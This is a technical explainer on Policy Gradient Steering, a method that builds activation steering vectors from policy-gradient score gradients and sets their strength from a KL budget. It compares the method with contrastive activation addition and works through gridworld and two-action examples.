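# Steering vectors built from policy gradients and scaled by a KL budget

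## What is being steered, and what the method needs

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an operator adds to the internal signals of a trained neural network while it runs, to change its behaviour. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Most research on steering vectors concerns language models, and researchers usually build the vector by comparing examples of wanted and unwanted text.

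In July 2026, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet of LIP6, a computer science laboratory at Sorbonne University in Paris, introduced a different construction in *Policy Gradient Steering*. They compute the vector from numerical scores of a network's actions and set its size by how far the network's choices may change. Their method, PGS, uses tools from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from rewards.

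### Policies, activations and offsets

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability for a given observation. It is written π(a|o), the probability of action a given observation o. A neural network can serve as a policy. For example, a chess network takes in a board position and returns a probability for every legal move, and one then plays the most likely move or samples one from those probabilities. A language model is also a policy. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, its actions are tokens (words or fragments of words), its observation is the text so far, and its policy is the distribution it predicts over the next token. It therefore generates a paragraph through many actions, one per token.

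The network turns an observation into probabilities through a series of layers. In a simple network, each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the activation, h. In a language model, every token has its own h at every layer. The last layer produces one raw score per action, called a logit. The softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network computes new activations for each observation, but its weights and biases stay the same.

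Steering replaces the activation h at one place in the network, the activation site, with h + αv. The steering vector v is the same for every observation. The strength α sets how far h moves along v. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the network unchanged.

Suppose the offset is added at the last hidden layer of a network with two actions, left and right. The logits are then a linear function of h, so the offset changes the gap between them by the same amount for every observation. If it shifts the gap by 1 in favour of left, the odds of left always grow by a factor of about 2.7. Where the original policy went left half the time, the steered policy goes left 73% of the time, and where the original went left 99% of the time, the steered policy does so 99.6% of the time. No value of α will make this offset favour left for one observation and right for another.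 An offset at an earlier layer is also the same for every observation, but the nonlinear layers after it can turn it into different changes for different observations.

In a plain feed-forward network, adding αv to an activation has the same effect as changing the biases of the next layer. A steering vector is therefore a very small edit to the network, with one number per unit rather than the one per connection that a weight change has. The operator stores the vector separately and can remove it.

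*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two older ways of adapting a language model. Retraining changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. The paper lists reversibility and precision among steering's strengths. It also warns that networks store many features in overlapping directions, so a vector meant for one behaviour can disturb others.

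For language models, prompting is a strong alternative to steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods of control on two Gemma-2 models in *AXBENCH* and found that plain prompting beat every activation-based method. But a chess network doesn't take instructions. Unless its designers built in a way to request a different style of play, changing its style after training requires changing its weights or activations.

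### Contrastive activation addition

The usual way to get a steering vector is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. It takes a set of examples that show the wanted behaviour and a set that show the opposite, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

v = mean of h over wanted examples − mean of h over unwanted examples

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They used pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question, one followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other by the letter of the answer that does not. They recorded the activations at the answer letter and subtracted one from the other, so that whatever the two prompts have in common cancels. At run time, they added the average difference at every token after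 the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy had a much smaller effect, and adding it slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

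The recipe takes little compute, since it only requires running the network forwards, and it is still in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) reviews the main alternatives and still adopts the difference of means. But two of the choices in CAA are weakly justified.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, using seven prompt formats. Vectors for the same behaviour, built from the same questions, often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). The formats worked about equally well on average, but steering made the wanted answer less likely on roughly a third of test questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the behaviour.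 Steering worked best when the activation differences within individual prompt pairs already pointed the same way, which suggests that some behaviours have no single direction that averaging those differences could find.

A more basic problem is that a difference of means measures how activations differ between two sets of examples, but not how moving the activations along that difference changes the network's choice. Poupart and colleagues point to a case where the method fails completely. If the activation depends only on the current observation, it is the same at the moment of decision whichever action follows, so the difference is zero.

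The other weak choice is the strength, α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses it in a simplified language model and checks the predictions on eleven real ones. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, while the probability mass gathers on a few extreme tokens. Tokens unrelated to the target peak at lower strengths than target tokens do, so there is a useful range in between, but its position shifts with the context. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly finds that the expression of personality traits peaks at low to moderate strengths and then declines, while the coherence of the text drops throughout. Panickssery and colleagues ran into the same limit and restricted their multipliers to a range in which the text stayed readable.

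A good value of α also doesn't carry over between layers or models, because activations vary greatly in size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a fixed α can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. It therefore expresses α as a fraction of the activation's length and tries eleven values from 0 to 1. This puts the sites on a common scale, but the scale still measures distance inside the network, and two changes to an activation can be equal in length and still have very different effects on the output.

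### Measuring how far the choices move

The alternative is to measure the change in the action probabilities themselves. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original distribution p and a steered distribution q over the same actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a policy that goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and suppose steering moves it to 0.7 and 0.3. Then

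KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087

Shifts of the same number of percentage points can have different KLs. A shift from 0.79 and 0.21 to 0.99 and 0.01 also moves 20 points, but its KL is about 0.46, five times as large, because it nearly eliminates an action that the original policy took about one time in five. The order of the two distributions also matters, since KL(q‖p) generally differs from KL(p‖q).

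The action KL of an intervention is the average of this number over many observations. A KL budget, written ε, is the amount of action KL that the operator allows, and PGS computes α from it. Because the budget limits the change in behaviour, the same value can apply to any layer and any method of adaptation, which allows fair comparisons. However, an average of 0.1 can come from a slight shift everywhere or a drastic one in a few situations. KL also doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so moving the coin-flipping policy to 30% left gives the same KL as moving it to 70%.

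### Trajectories, rewards and returns

PGS uses scores to find the steering direction. A trajectory records each observation and the action that followed it, in order, from start to finish. A reward is a number attached to each step. Someone chooses the reward after training to express the behaviour they now want, and it may be unrelated to what the network originally learned to do. In football, for example, the reward could be one point for each completed pass.

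Rewards often arrive later than the decisions that earned them, so each decision gets a return, G, which adds up the rewards from that step onward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed pass and 2 for a shot, and a three-step trajectory consists of a pass, a run with the ball and a shot.

| Step | Reward | Return with γ = 0.5 | Return with γ = 1 |
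|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 1 + 0.5·0 + 0.25·2 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| Run | 0 | 0 + 0.5·2 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Shot | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The run earned no reward itself, but it receives credit because a shot followed. With γ = 1 it receives as much credit as the shot, and with γ = 0.5 it receives half as much. With γ = 0, each action would be credited only with its own immediate reward, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the myopic case. In ordinary training, discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end and favours reaching a goal quickly. In PGS, discounting only determines how much a later outcome counts towards an earlier decision.

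The contrastive setting is a special case of this kind of scoring. If every wanted trajectory scores +1 and every unwanted one scores −1, the data are the same two sets that CAA would compare. A scalar reward can also represent that one trajectory was slightly better than another, or that a single trajectory contained both good and bad decisions.

### The problem PGS sets itself

Scored behaviour is normally used for retraining, and Poupart and colleagues use three kinds of retraining as comparisons. Fine-tuning continues training the network's own weights with the new reward. LoRA, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. ReFT, from *ReFT* (2024), also freezes the weights but trains a small function that edits the activations, so its edit can vary with the activation it receives.

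Given a trained policy and a small batch of scored trajectories (for instance, forty chess puzzles per objective), PGS looks for one fixed offset that raises the steered policy's expected return. The operator should be able to turn the offset up or down, add it to offsets for other objectives, and remove it to restore the original policy exactly.

The goal concerns what the policy will do once steered, but the trajectories are collected before steering, from either the original policy or some other player. A steered policy will reach situations that the batch hardly covers, and as it moves further from the original, the batch provides less information about it. Besides making comparisons fair, a KL budget therefore keeps the policy near the behaviour on which the scores were collected.

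The operator must supply a reward, which can be any number, even a simple count of events, because PGS never differentiates it. The operator also needs access to the network's internals, because PGS computes the direction from gradients of the action probabilities with respect to the activation. This requires running the network backwards as well as forwards, which CAA does not require. Someone who can reach a model only through its inputs and outputs therefore cannot use PGS.

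Researchers had already steered decision-making systems other than language models. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers robot policies using activations from successful and failed attempts at a task, but it multiplies the activation by a matrix, whereas PGS adds a vector. The PGS formulas apply unchanged to a language model, since it is a policy over tokens, but Poupart and colleagues tested PGS only on game-playing policies, in a small gridworld, chess puzzles and simulated football.

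## Deriving the direction from scored actions

PGS computes its steering vector as an average over recorded decisions:

v = E[ ρ · (G − b) · ∇_h log π(a|o) ]

For each decision, G is the return that followed it. The baseline b is a reference value for the return, and the importance ratio ρ equals 1 unless a different policy made the decision. The last factor is the score gradient, a vector with as many entries as the activation h. It points in the direction in which a small change to h would most increase the log-probability of the chosen action. Decisions with returns above the baseline add their score gradients to v, and those with returns below it subtract theirs.

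Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of training algorithms with this form, called REINFORCE, and used them to adjust a network's weights. Poupart and colleagues instead differentiate with respect to the activation, which gives an offset they can store and add to activations.

### The likelihood-ratio identity

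Take a single decision, and let R(a) be the score of action a. Add a small offset δ to the activation, so that the policy now picks action a with probability π_δ(a|o). The expected score is

J(δ) = Σ π_δ(a|o) · R(a)

with the sum running over all actions. The scores themselves do not depend on δ, so the gradient of J is Σ ∇π_δ(a|o) · R(a). This sum needs the score of every action, including actions that nobody tried. The derivative of a logarithm solves the problem. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, one can write ∇π as π · ∇log π, and then

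∇J = Σ π(a|o) · R(a) · ∇log π(a|o) = E[ R(a) · ∇log π(a|o) ]

The gradient is now an average over actions the policy takes. We can estimate it by sampling actions from the policy, multiplying each action's score by the gradient of its log-probability, ∇log π, and averaging the results. Common actions appear more often in the sample, and the division by π in ∇log π = ∇π/π compensates for that.

Williams proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. It requires no derivative of the reward and no model of the environment. Williams also showed that when a network is random only in its final choice, ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient back through the deterministic layers before it. PGS relies on this when it backpropagates from the log-probability of the chosen action to the activation site.

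### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy at a fork takes the upper route with probability 0.43 and the lower route with probability 0.57, which are close to the odds of the unsteered policy in Poupart and colleagues' gridworld. The operator prefers the upper route, so that route earns a return of +1 and the lower route earns −1. Suppose also that the upper route's logit minus the lower route's equals w·h, the dot product of a fixed unit vector w and the activation h. At the last hidden layer, w would come from the difference between the two actions' output weights.

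The softmax over two actions gives π(upper) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)). Differentiating the logarithms gives the score gradients:

∇_h log π(upper) = (1 − 0.43) · w = 0.57w

∇_h log π(lower) = −0.43w

The less likely action has the longer score gradient. With no baseline and ρ = 1, the steering vector is

v = 0.43 · (+1) · 0.57w + 0.57 · (−1) · (−0.43w) = 0.245w + 0.245w = 0.490w

Both routes contribute in the same direction, because making the lower route less likely makes the upper route more likely.

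We can check the result by steering. The unsteered policy's expected return is 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14. Adding 0.5w to the activation raises the gap between the logits by 0.5, which raises the probability of the upper route to 0.554 and the expected return to 0.109. The gain is 0.249, close to the gradient's estimate of 0.5 · 0.490 = 0.245. For an offset of 3w, the gradient's estimate is 1.47, but the actual gain is 1.02, since no probability can exceed 1. The vector v therefore gives a direction and an initial slope, while the KL budget sets how far to steer.

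### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline can change with the observation but not with the action. Subtracting one leaves the expected vector unchanged, because the score gradients at any observation average to zero under the policy's own probabilities:

Σ π(a|o) · ∇log π(a|o) = Σ ∇π(a|o) = ∇ Σ π(a|o) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. In the example, 0.43 · 0.57w − 0.57 · 0.43w = 0. Because b is the same for every action at an observation, it multiplies this whole sum and contributes nothing.

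In a small batch the score gradients do not cancel exactly, so the baseline matters. Suppose the two routes earn 11 and 9 instead of +1 and −1. The preference is the same, and so is the expected vector, 0.490w. But suppose that in a batch of ten decisions the policy happens to take the upper route three times and the lower route seven times. Without a baseline, the batch gives

v = (3 · 11 · 0.57w − 7 · 9 · 0.43w) / 10 = −0.83w

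which points the wrong way. The lower route earned less each time, but it earned a positive return more often. About 31% of batches of ten have this problem. With a baseline of 10, the same batch gives (3 · 0.57w + 7 · 0.43w) / 10 = 0.47w, and every possible batch points the right way. Williams describes the same effect in training. If all rewards are positive and the baseline is zero, a two-action unit follows a biased random walk and can settle on the worse action, whereas a baseline between the two rewards always moves it towards the better one.

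The baseline that minimises noise generally differs from the average return, as Williams notes. In the original example, with returns of +1 and −1, the average return is −0.14 but the best baseline is +0.14. With that baseline, an upper decision contributes 0.86 · 0.57w and a lower decision contributes −1.14 · −0.43w. Both equal 0.490w, so a single decision gives the exact answer. Real problems have more actions and observations, which makes the ideal baseline harder to estimate. In simulations that Williams cites, it gave only a slight gain in speed over the average.

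In their main gridworld experiments, Poupart and colleagues subtract the batch's mean return. This mean includes the return of the decision being scored, so it is not strictly independent of the action. For n independent one-step decisions, this overlap multiplies the expected vector by 1 − 1/n, which shortens it without changing its direction. Decisions within one trajectory are not independent, so the overlap can also change the direction.

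### From one decision to a trajectory

In a trajectory, an action affects not only its own reward but also the observations that follow. One might expect the gradient to require a model of how the environment responds. It does not, because the probability of a trajectory is a product:

p(τ) = p(o_0) · π(a_0|o_0) · P(o_1|o_0, a_0) · π(a_1|o_1) · …

Here P stands for the environment's response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the offset δ appears only in the policy's terms. The environment's terms therefore drop out when one differentiates:

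∇log p(τ) = Σ ∇log π(a_t|o_t)

with the sum running over the steps of the trajectory. Applying the likelihood-ratio identity to whole trajectories gives the gradient of the expected return as the average of the trajectory's total reward multiplied by this sum.

One more simplification reduces the noise. A decision cannot change rewards that arrived before it, so those rewards act like a baseline for that decision and average out to zero. Each decision then needs only the return from its own step onward. For γ = 1,

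∇J = E[ Σ G_t · ∇log π(a_t|o_t) ]

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved a general form of this result, the policy gradient theorem, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Its formula contains no derivative of the state distribution. An action's effect on later states enters through the return, so if turning left leads to a place with more reward, turning left has a higher G. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the theorem as replacing a sensitivity analysis of the whole system with a correlation between the score gradient and the value of the action.

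When γ is below 1, the exact gradient of the discounted return from the start multiplies the term for step t by an extra factor of γ^t. With γ = 0.5, the sixth decision (t = 5) would count 1/32 as much as the first. The PGS formula omits this factor and weights all recorded decisions equally, as most policy gradient algorithms do. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) points out that an update without the factor accounts for how the policy changes the value of states, but not properly for how it changes which states occur. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return and proves that the bias of this approximation is at most proportional to 1 − γ.

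Equal weights are usually better for steering, because an operator who wants more passes throughout a football match has no reason to neglect everything after the first few seconds. But when γ is below 1, v only approximates the gradient of the total reward.

### One offset shared by all observations

The derivation so far works for any quantity δ that changes the policy. In PGS, δ is a single offset that acts on the activation at every observation, so its total derivative is the sum of the derivatives at each observation. Williams uses the same rule for recurrent networks, where one weight acts at every time step.

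Log π depends only on h + δ, so at δ = 0 its gradient with respect to the offset equals its gradient with respect to the activation. The gradient of the expected return with respect to the shared offset is therefore the sum of G · ∇_h log π(a|o) over the decisions in a trajectory, averaged over trajectories. PGS averages over decisions instead of summing, which changes only the vector's length, and the KL budget later compensates for length. So if the policy itself produced the data and γ = 1, v points in expectation along the policy gradient at δ = 0 for one offset shared by all observations.

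The equivalence with a bias change in a plain feed-forward network takes one line of algebra. If the next layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds biases c, then with steering it computes

W(h + αv) + c = Wh + (c + αWv)

so the biases of the next layer change by αWv. Training those biases directly would give a different change. Let u be the vector that the PGS formula would give if one differentiated with respect to those biases directly. By the chain rule, v = Wᵀu, so steering changes the biases by αWWᵀu, whereas a policy gradient step on the biases would change them by a multiple of u. For two units that each read one number, with weights 2 and 1, and u = (1, 1), steering changes the biases in the ratio 4 to 1. The biases of units with large incoming weights therefore move more. Steering also cannot produce every bias change when the next layer has more units than h has numbers.

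This equivalence takes a different form in transformer language models, where the offset acts like a bias on the output of the layer it follows. Changing one bias in the next layer would not reproduce the offset, because a layer's output also travels directly to all later layers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) implements steering as an output bias, adding a trainable vector that starts at zero to the layer's output.

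### Decisions made by another policy

An operator may want to use decisions from another player, for instance one that already shows the wanted behaviour. Call that player's policy μ. It takes actions at different rates from π, so a plain average over its decisions gives the wrong weights. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, correct for this by multiplying each decision by the importance ratio

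ρ = π(a|o) / μ(a|o)

Each action occurs with probability μ(a|o), and multiplying by ρ replaces that with π(a|o). Suppose a player at the fork takes the upper route 90% of the time. The ratios are 0.43/0.9 = 0.478 for the upper route and 0.57/0.1 = 5.7 for the lower, and the average is

0.9 · 0.478 · 0.57w + 0.1 · 5.7 · 0.43w = 0.490w

as before. Without the ratios it would be 0.556w. At a single fork the extra length does no harm, but v adds up contributions from many observations, and wrong lengths there can change its direction. The baseline proof also fails without the ratios. The player's score gradients average 0.9 · 0.57w − 0.1 · 0.43w = 0.47w instead of zero, so the choice of baseline would change the expected vector.

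The correction adds noise. In this example, each lower-route decision has a ratio twelve times that of an upper-route one, so the result from a small batch depends heavily on how many lower-route decisions it contains. The operator also has to know the other player's probabilities, which a record of human games does not include.

More seriously, ρ corrects the choice of action at each recorded observation but not how often that observation occurs. If the other player spends nine tenths of its time in the left half of a map and π spends one tenth there, nine tenths of the data still comes from the left half. The returns also reflect the other player's later actions. A pass towards goal may earn a high return because that player then scores, even if π would have lost the ball. Degris and colleagues correct for this by applying further ratios to later rewards, but PGS uses the recorded return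 unchanged. Poupart and colleagues therefore call their formula an approximation for data from another policy.

A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the decisions along a trajectory, and the product can become very large. Ten decisions with a ratio of 2 each give a weight of 1,024. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) explains that capping the product limits the noise but can add substantial bias, while a single ratio per decision varies less. Capped single ratios are still in use, for example in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026), which trains a model partly on answers from steered copies of itself and gives each token a bounded importance weight.

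The uncorrected states matter especially for PGS because all observations share its offset, so changing the offset to improve the choices in one state can also affect the choices in others. Degris and colleagues first claimed guarantees for their method with general policies, but an erratum restricts the guarantees to policies with separate parameters for each state. The weights on different states hardly matter for those policies, because a change in one state does not affect the choices in another.

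Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, constructed an example in which the method fails. From a start state, action A0 leads to state S1 and action A1 leads to state S2. The policy receives the same input in S1 and S2, so it must act the same way in both, although A0 is better in S1 and A1 is better in S2. The policy being trained takes A0 90% of the time and so mostly reaches S1, but the player that supplies the data takes A1 75% of the time and mostly reaches S2. Updates with single ratios therefore favour A1 in both states. As S1 then becomes less rewarding, the policy gradually stops going there and ends up taking A1 everywhere, with a lower score than it started with. Imani and colleagues used exact values for the actions, so noise was not the cause. When they also reweighted the states, the policy reached the best solution.

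PGS takes one gradient at the original policy, so it avoids the gradual decline caused by repeated updates. But in this example, the first update already pushes the shared choice in the wrong direction, and a PGS vector built from the same data would contain the same error.

### Why a contrast of activations is zero at the decision

At the fork, contrastive activation addition has nothing to work with. The upper and lower trajectories share the same observation there, so in a network whose activation depends only on the observation,

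h(upper) − h(lower) = h − h = 0

More data does not help, since the average of any number of copies of h is still h. The activation is the input to the choice, so it is the same whichever action the policy then samples. At this activation, the score gradient is 0.57w for one action and −0.43w for the other, so PGS can distinguish the routes.

In practice, researchers average activations over whole trajectories, and the difference between the averages is usually not zero. But this difference comes from observations after the fork, such as squares on the upper route versus squares on the lower one, so it reflects where each choice led. Adding it at the fork doesn't necessarily make either choice more likely, and in Poupart and colleagues' gridworld it had little effect on the choice.

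The argument applies only to activations from before the decision, but researchers usually record a language model's activations after it has read the behaviour. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), for instance, builds vectors against social bias from the same kind of answer-letter pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used. The two prompts in a pair first differ at the answer letter, so a model that reads from left to right would have identical activations for both at the token before it, and the contrast there would be zero. *VSPO* (2026) has a stronger model rewrite responses in opposite directions to produce its two sets. Contrasts recorded after the behaviour are not zero, but they can steer a model only to the extent that the features that represent a behaviour in text also help to produce it.

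Scoring wanted trajectories +1 and unwanted ones −1 gives PGS the same data as a contrastive method, but not the same vector. If every decision takes its trajectory's score as its return and the two sets contain equally many decisions, then with ρ = 1 and no baseline the PGS formula becomes

v = ½ · (mean score gradient over wanted decisions − mean score gradient over unwanted decisions)

This is half the contrastive formula, with score gradients in place of activations. For one decision of each kind at the fork, it gives ½ · (0.57w + 0.43w) = 0.5w, while contrasting activations gives zero.

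### What the average discards

Each observation has its own best direction, and PGS averages these into one. Suppose the policy meets a second fork as often as the first, with the same probabilities and returns, but there the wanted action becomes more likely when the activation moves along −w. The first fork contributes 0.490w and the second −0.490w, so the average is zero, even though either fork would be easy to steer with its own offset. If the first fork instead makes up 70% of the data, v = 0.7 · 0.490w − 0.3 · 0.490w = 0.196w, and steering along v improves the choice at the first fork but worsens it at the second.

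The average also depends mostly on close decisions. With returns of +1 and −1, a two-action observation contributes 2p(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the wanted action. That is 0.5w when p = 0.5 but about 0.02w when p = 0.01. Observations where the policy almost always chooses the unwanted action therefore add very little to the vector, even though the policy needs much more correction there.

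The KL budget can hide such a failure because it sets the size of the intervention regardless of the length of v. If the contributions nearly cancel, the strength α increases to compensate, which amplifies the sampling noise left in v. The resulting intervention has the requested size but a largely arbitrary direction.

Moving to another activation site may help, since two observations that need opposite offsets at one layer may need similar ones at another. Constant offsets can also be very effective in larger networks. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), training only steering vectors with reinforcement learning improved an image model's scores more than standard reinforcement learning did.

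## Deriving the strength from a KL budget

PGS computes the strength α from the KL budget ε:

α = √( 2ε / vᵀFv )

Here F is the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of the score gradients:

F = E[ ∇_h log π(a|o) · ∇_h log π(a|o)ᵀ ]

F is a d × d matrix, where d is the number of entries in the activation. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th entries of the score gradient. The average is over the recorded observations and, at each one, over actions sampled from the policy. The directional curvature, vᵀFv, is a single number that measures how fast the action KL grows along v.

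### Expanding the action KL

Take one observation and a small offset δ. The KL between the original and the steered probabilities is

K(δ) = Σ π(a|o) · [ log π(a|o) − log π_δ(a|o) ]

At δ = 0 the two distributions are the same, so K(0) = 0. Only the last term depends on δ, so the slope there is

∇K(0) = −Σ π(a|o) · ∇log π(a|o) = 0

The sum is zero because the score gradients average to zero under the policy's own probabilities, which is also why a baseline leaves the expected vector unchanged. The result also follows without algebra. A KL divergence is never negative, and K is zero at δ = 0, so K has a minimum there and its slope is zero.

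For the second derivative, differentiate ∇log π = ∇π / π once more:

∇²log π = ∇²π / π − ∇log π · ∇log πᵀ

Averaging under the policy and changing the sign gives

∇²K(0) = −Σ ∇²π + Σ π · ∇log π · ∇log πᵀ

The first sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 for every δ. The second is the Fisher matrix for this observation. Averaging over observations and setting δ = αv,

action KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ α² vᵀFv

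Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for α gives the strength formula.

The length of v doesn't affect the offset αv, because doubling v quadruples vᵀFv and halves α. The offset grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the offset takes four times the KL. A budget of 0.1 moves an even choice between two actions to about 71% and 29%.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) uses the same expansion to limit how far each training update changes a policy. TRPO applies it to the network's weights, whereas PGS applies it to an offset in the activation. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) derives the matrix for the inner layers of language models and writes it as JᵀHJ. J describes how the layers after the activation site transform a small offset, and H describes how sensitive the final softmax is to the result. The same offset can have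 very different curvatures at different layers because each layer between the activation site and the softmax stretches or shrinks it.

### Measuring the curvature

For an activation with 4,096 numbers, F has almost 17 million entries. PGS needs only one number from it, and a rearrangement gives that number without building the matrix:

vᵀFv = E[ (v · ∇_h log π(a|o))² ]

The dot product in brackets is the rate at which the log-probability of an action changes as α grows. One squares this rate for each action and averages the results. The average must use the policy's own action probabilities, because averaging over actions recorded from another player would generally give a different number. With a short list of actions, one can avoid sampling noise by summing over all of them, weighted by probability. Schulman and colleagues also sum over actions rather than relying on the sampled ones,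 although in their experiments policies improved at a similar rate either way.

For chess, Poupart and colleagues estimate the curvature directly from the KL. They run the network with α = 0.001 and α = −0.001 and compute the KL between the original and steered move probabilities. At such small strengths, the KL is almost exactly ½ · 0.001² · vᵀFv, so multiplying it by two million gives the curvature. Averaging the two results cancels the third-order error, which has opposite signs at the two strengths.

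Once v is known, this measurement needs only forward passes. It also works for weight changes, so the same procedure can give LoRA and fine-tuning the same budget as PGS. However, the KL values are tiny. For the two-action policy of the previous section, with v = 0.490w, the KL at α = 0.001 is about 0.00000003. Single-precision rounding errors can be about as large, so the calculation may need higher precision or a longer v.

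### How accurate the formula is

In that example the policy takes the upper route with probability 0.43. The score gradients are 0.57w and −0.43w, so

F = 0.43 · 0.57² wwᵀ + 0.57 · 0.43² wwᵀ = 0.245wwᵀ

Since w has length 1, the directional curvature is 0.245 · 0.490² ≈ 0.0589. A budget of 0.1 gives

α = √(0.2 / 0.0589) ≈ 1.84

and an offset of 0.90w. The probability of the upper route rises from 0.43 to 0.65, and the true KL is 0.101. With α = −1.84, the policy moves towards the lower route instead, and the true KL is 0.093. The formula is less accurate for larger budgets:

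| Budget | α | New probability of upper route | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.65 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 4.12 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 8.24 | 0.98 | 1.48 |

The true KL falls short of large budgets because the policy can barely change once it is nearly certain to take the upper route. Beyond that point, each unit of offset along w adds about 0.57 to the KL, while the quadratic approximation keeps getting steeper.

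The true KL can also exceed the budget, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose the policy takes the upper route only 1% of the time. The curvature along w is now 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0099, so a budget of 0.1 gives an offset of 4.49w. That raises the upper route's probability to 47%, and the true KL is 0.59, almost six times the budget. An action the policy rarely takes contributes little to F, but its odds grow exponentially with the offset, so it can dominate the KL of a larger step.

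*The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome, 2026) constructs a much more extreme case. Four outcomes, which could be a policy's actions at one state, have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the three with positive scores have probabilities of a few in a billion or less. For a KL budget of 0.1, the quadratic formula gives a step of about 2,900, whose true KL is about 8,600. The longest step that stays within the budget is about 6.

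They also prove that two such distributions can have the same gradient and Fisher information even though no single step length works well for both. So no formula based only on those two quantities can choose the right length in every case. In their setting, the remaining option is to sample often enough to estimate the rare probability. A neural policy makes part of this easier because the network outputs the probability of every action, so one can compute the KL at a given observation exactly. Rare observations remain a problem because a small batch may not contain them.

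### Checking the real KL

The formula divides by the curvature along v, so it can give a very large strength when that curvature is close to zero. Suppose v raises the input of a hidden unit by 1 for each unit of α. The unit outputs zero for negative inputs, and its input is −5 at every fitted observation. A small offset leaves its output at zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the curvature. If the rest of v contributes 0.0001, a budget of 0.1 gives α = √(0.2/0.0001) ≈ 45. But the unit switches on at α = 5, and the calculation omits its effect on the actions beyond that point. In Poupart and colleagues' gridworld, one LoRA direction had almost no curvature, and LoRA kept to the common budget less reliably than the other methods.

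*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) uses a worst-case bound instead. Whatever the original probabilities, the KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. The paper's rule also allows for how quickly the offset's effect on the logits can change, and it has a separate formula for vectors with no first-order effect. The bound is too cautious when the favoured action is rare. For the policy that chooses the upper route 1% of the time, if the offset moves the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, the bound limits the offset to 0.89w. The true KL is then 0.005, a twentieth of the budget.

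A more direct remedy is to try the strength from the formula, measure the KL and shrink the step if the KL is too large. TRPO does this with a backtracking line search. The code in OpenAI's guide *Trust Region Policy Optimization* repeatedly multiplies the step by 0.8 by default until the KL is within the budget and the estimated performance has improved. For the policy with the 1% action, three reductions lower the KL from 0.59 to 0.27, 0.13 and then 0.063, which is within the budget of 0.1. The offset is then 2.30w. A finer search would get closer to the offset that uses the whole budget, which is about 2.7w.

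Backtracking only shortens steps, so it would not correct the example in which a budget of 2 produces a KL of 1.48. Poupart and colleagues did not use it in PGS and list it as a future extension. In TRPO, the approximation also has to hold over a smaller range, since the default budget in OpenAI's guide is 0.01 per update, a tenth of the budget PGS uses for its single step.

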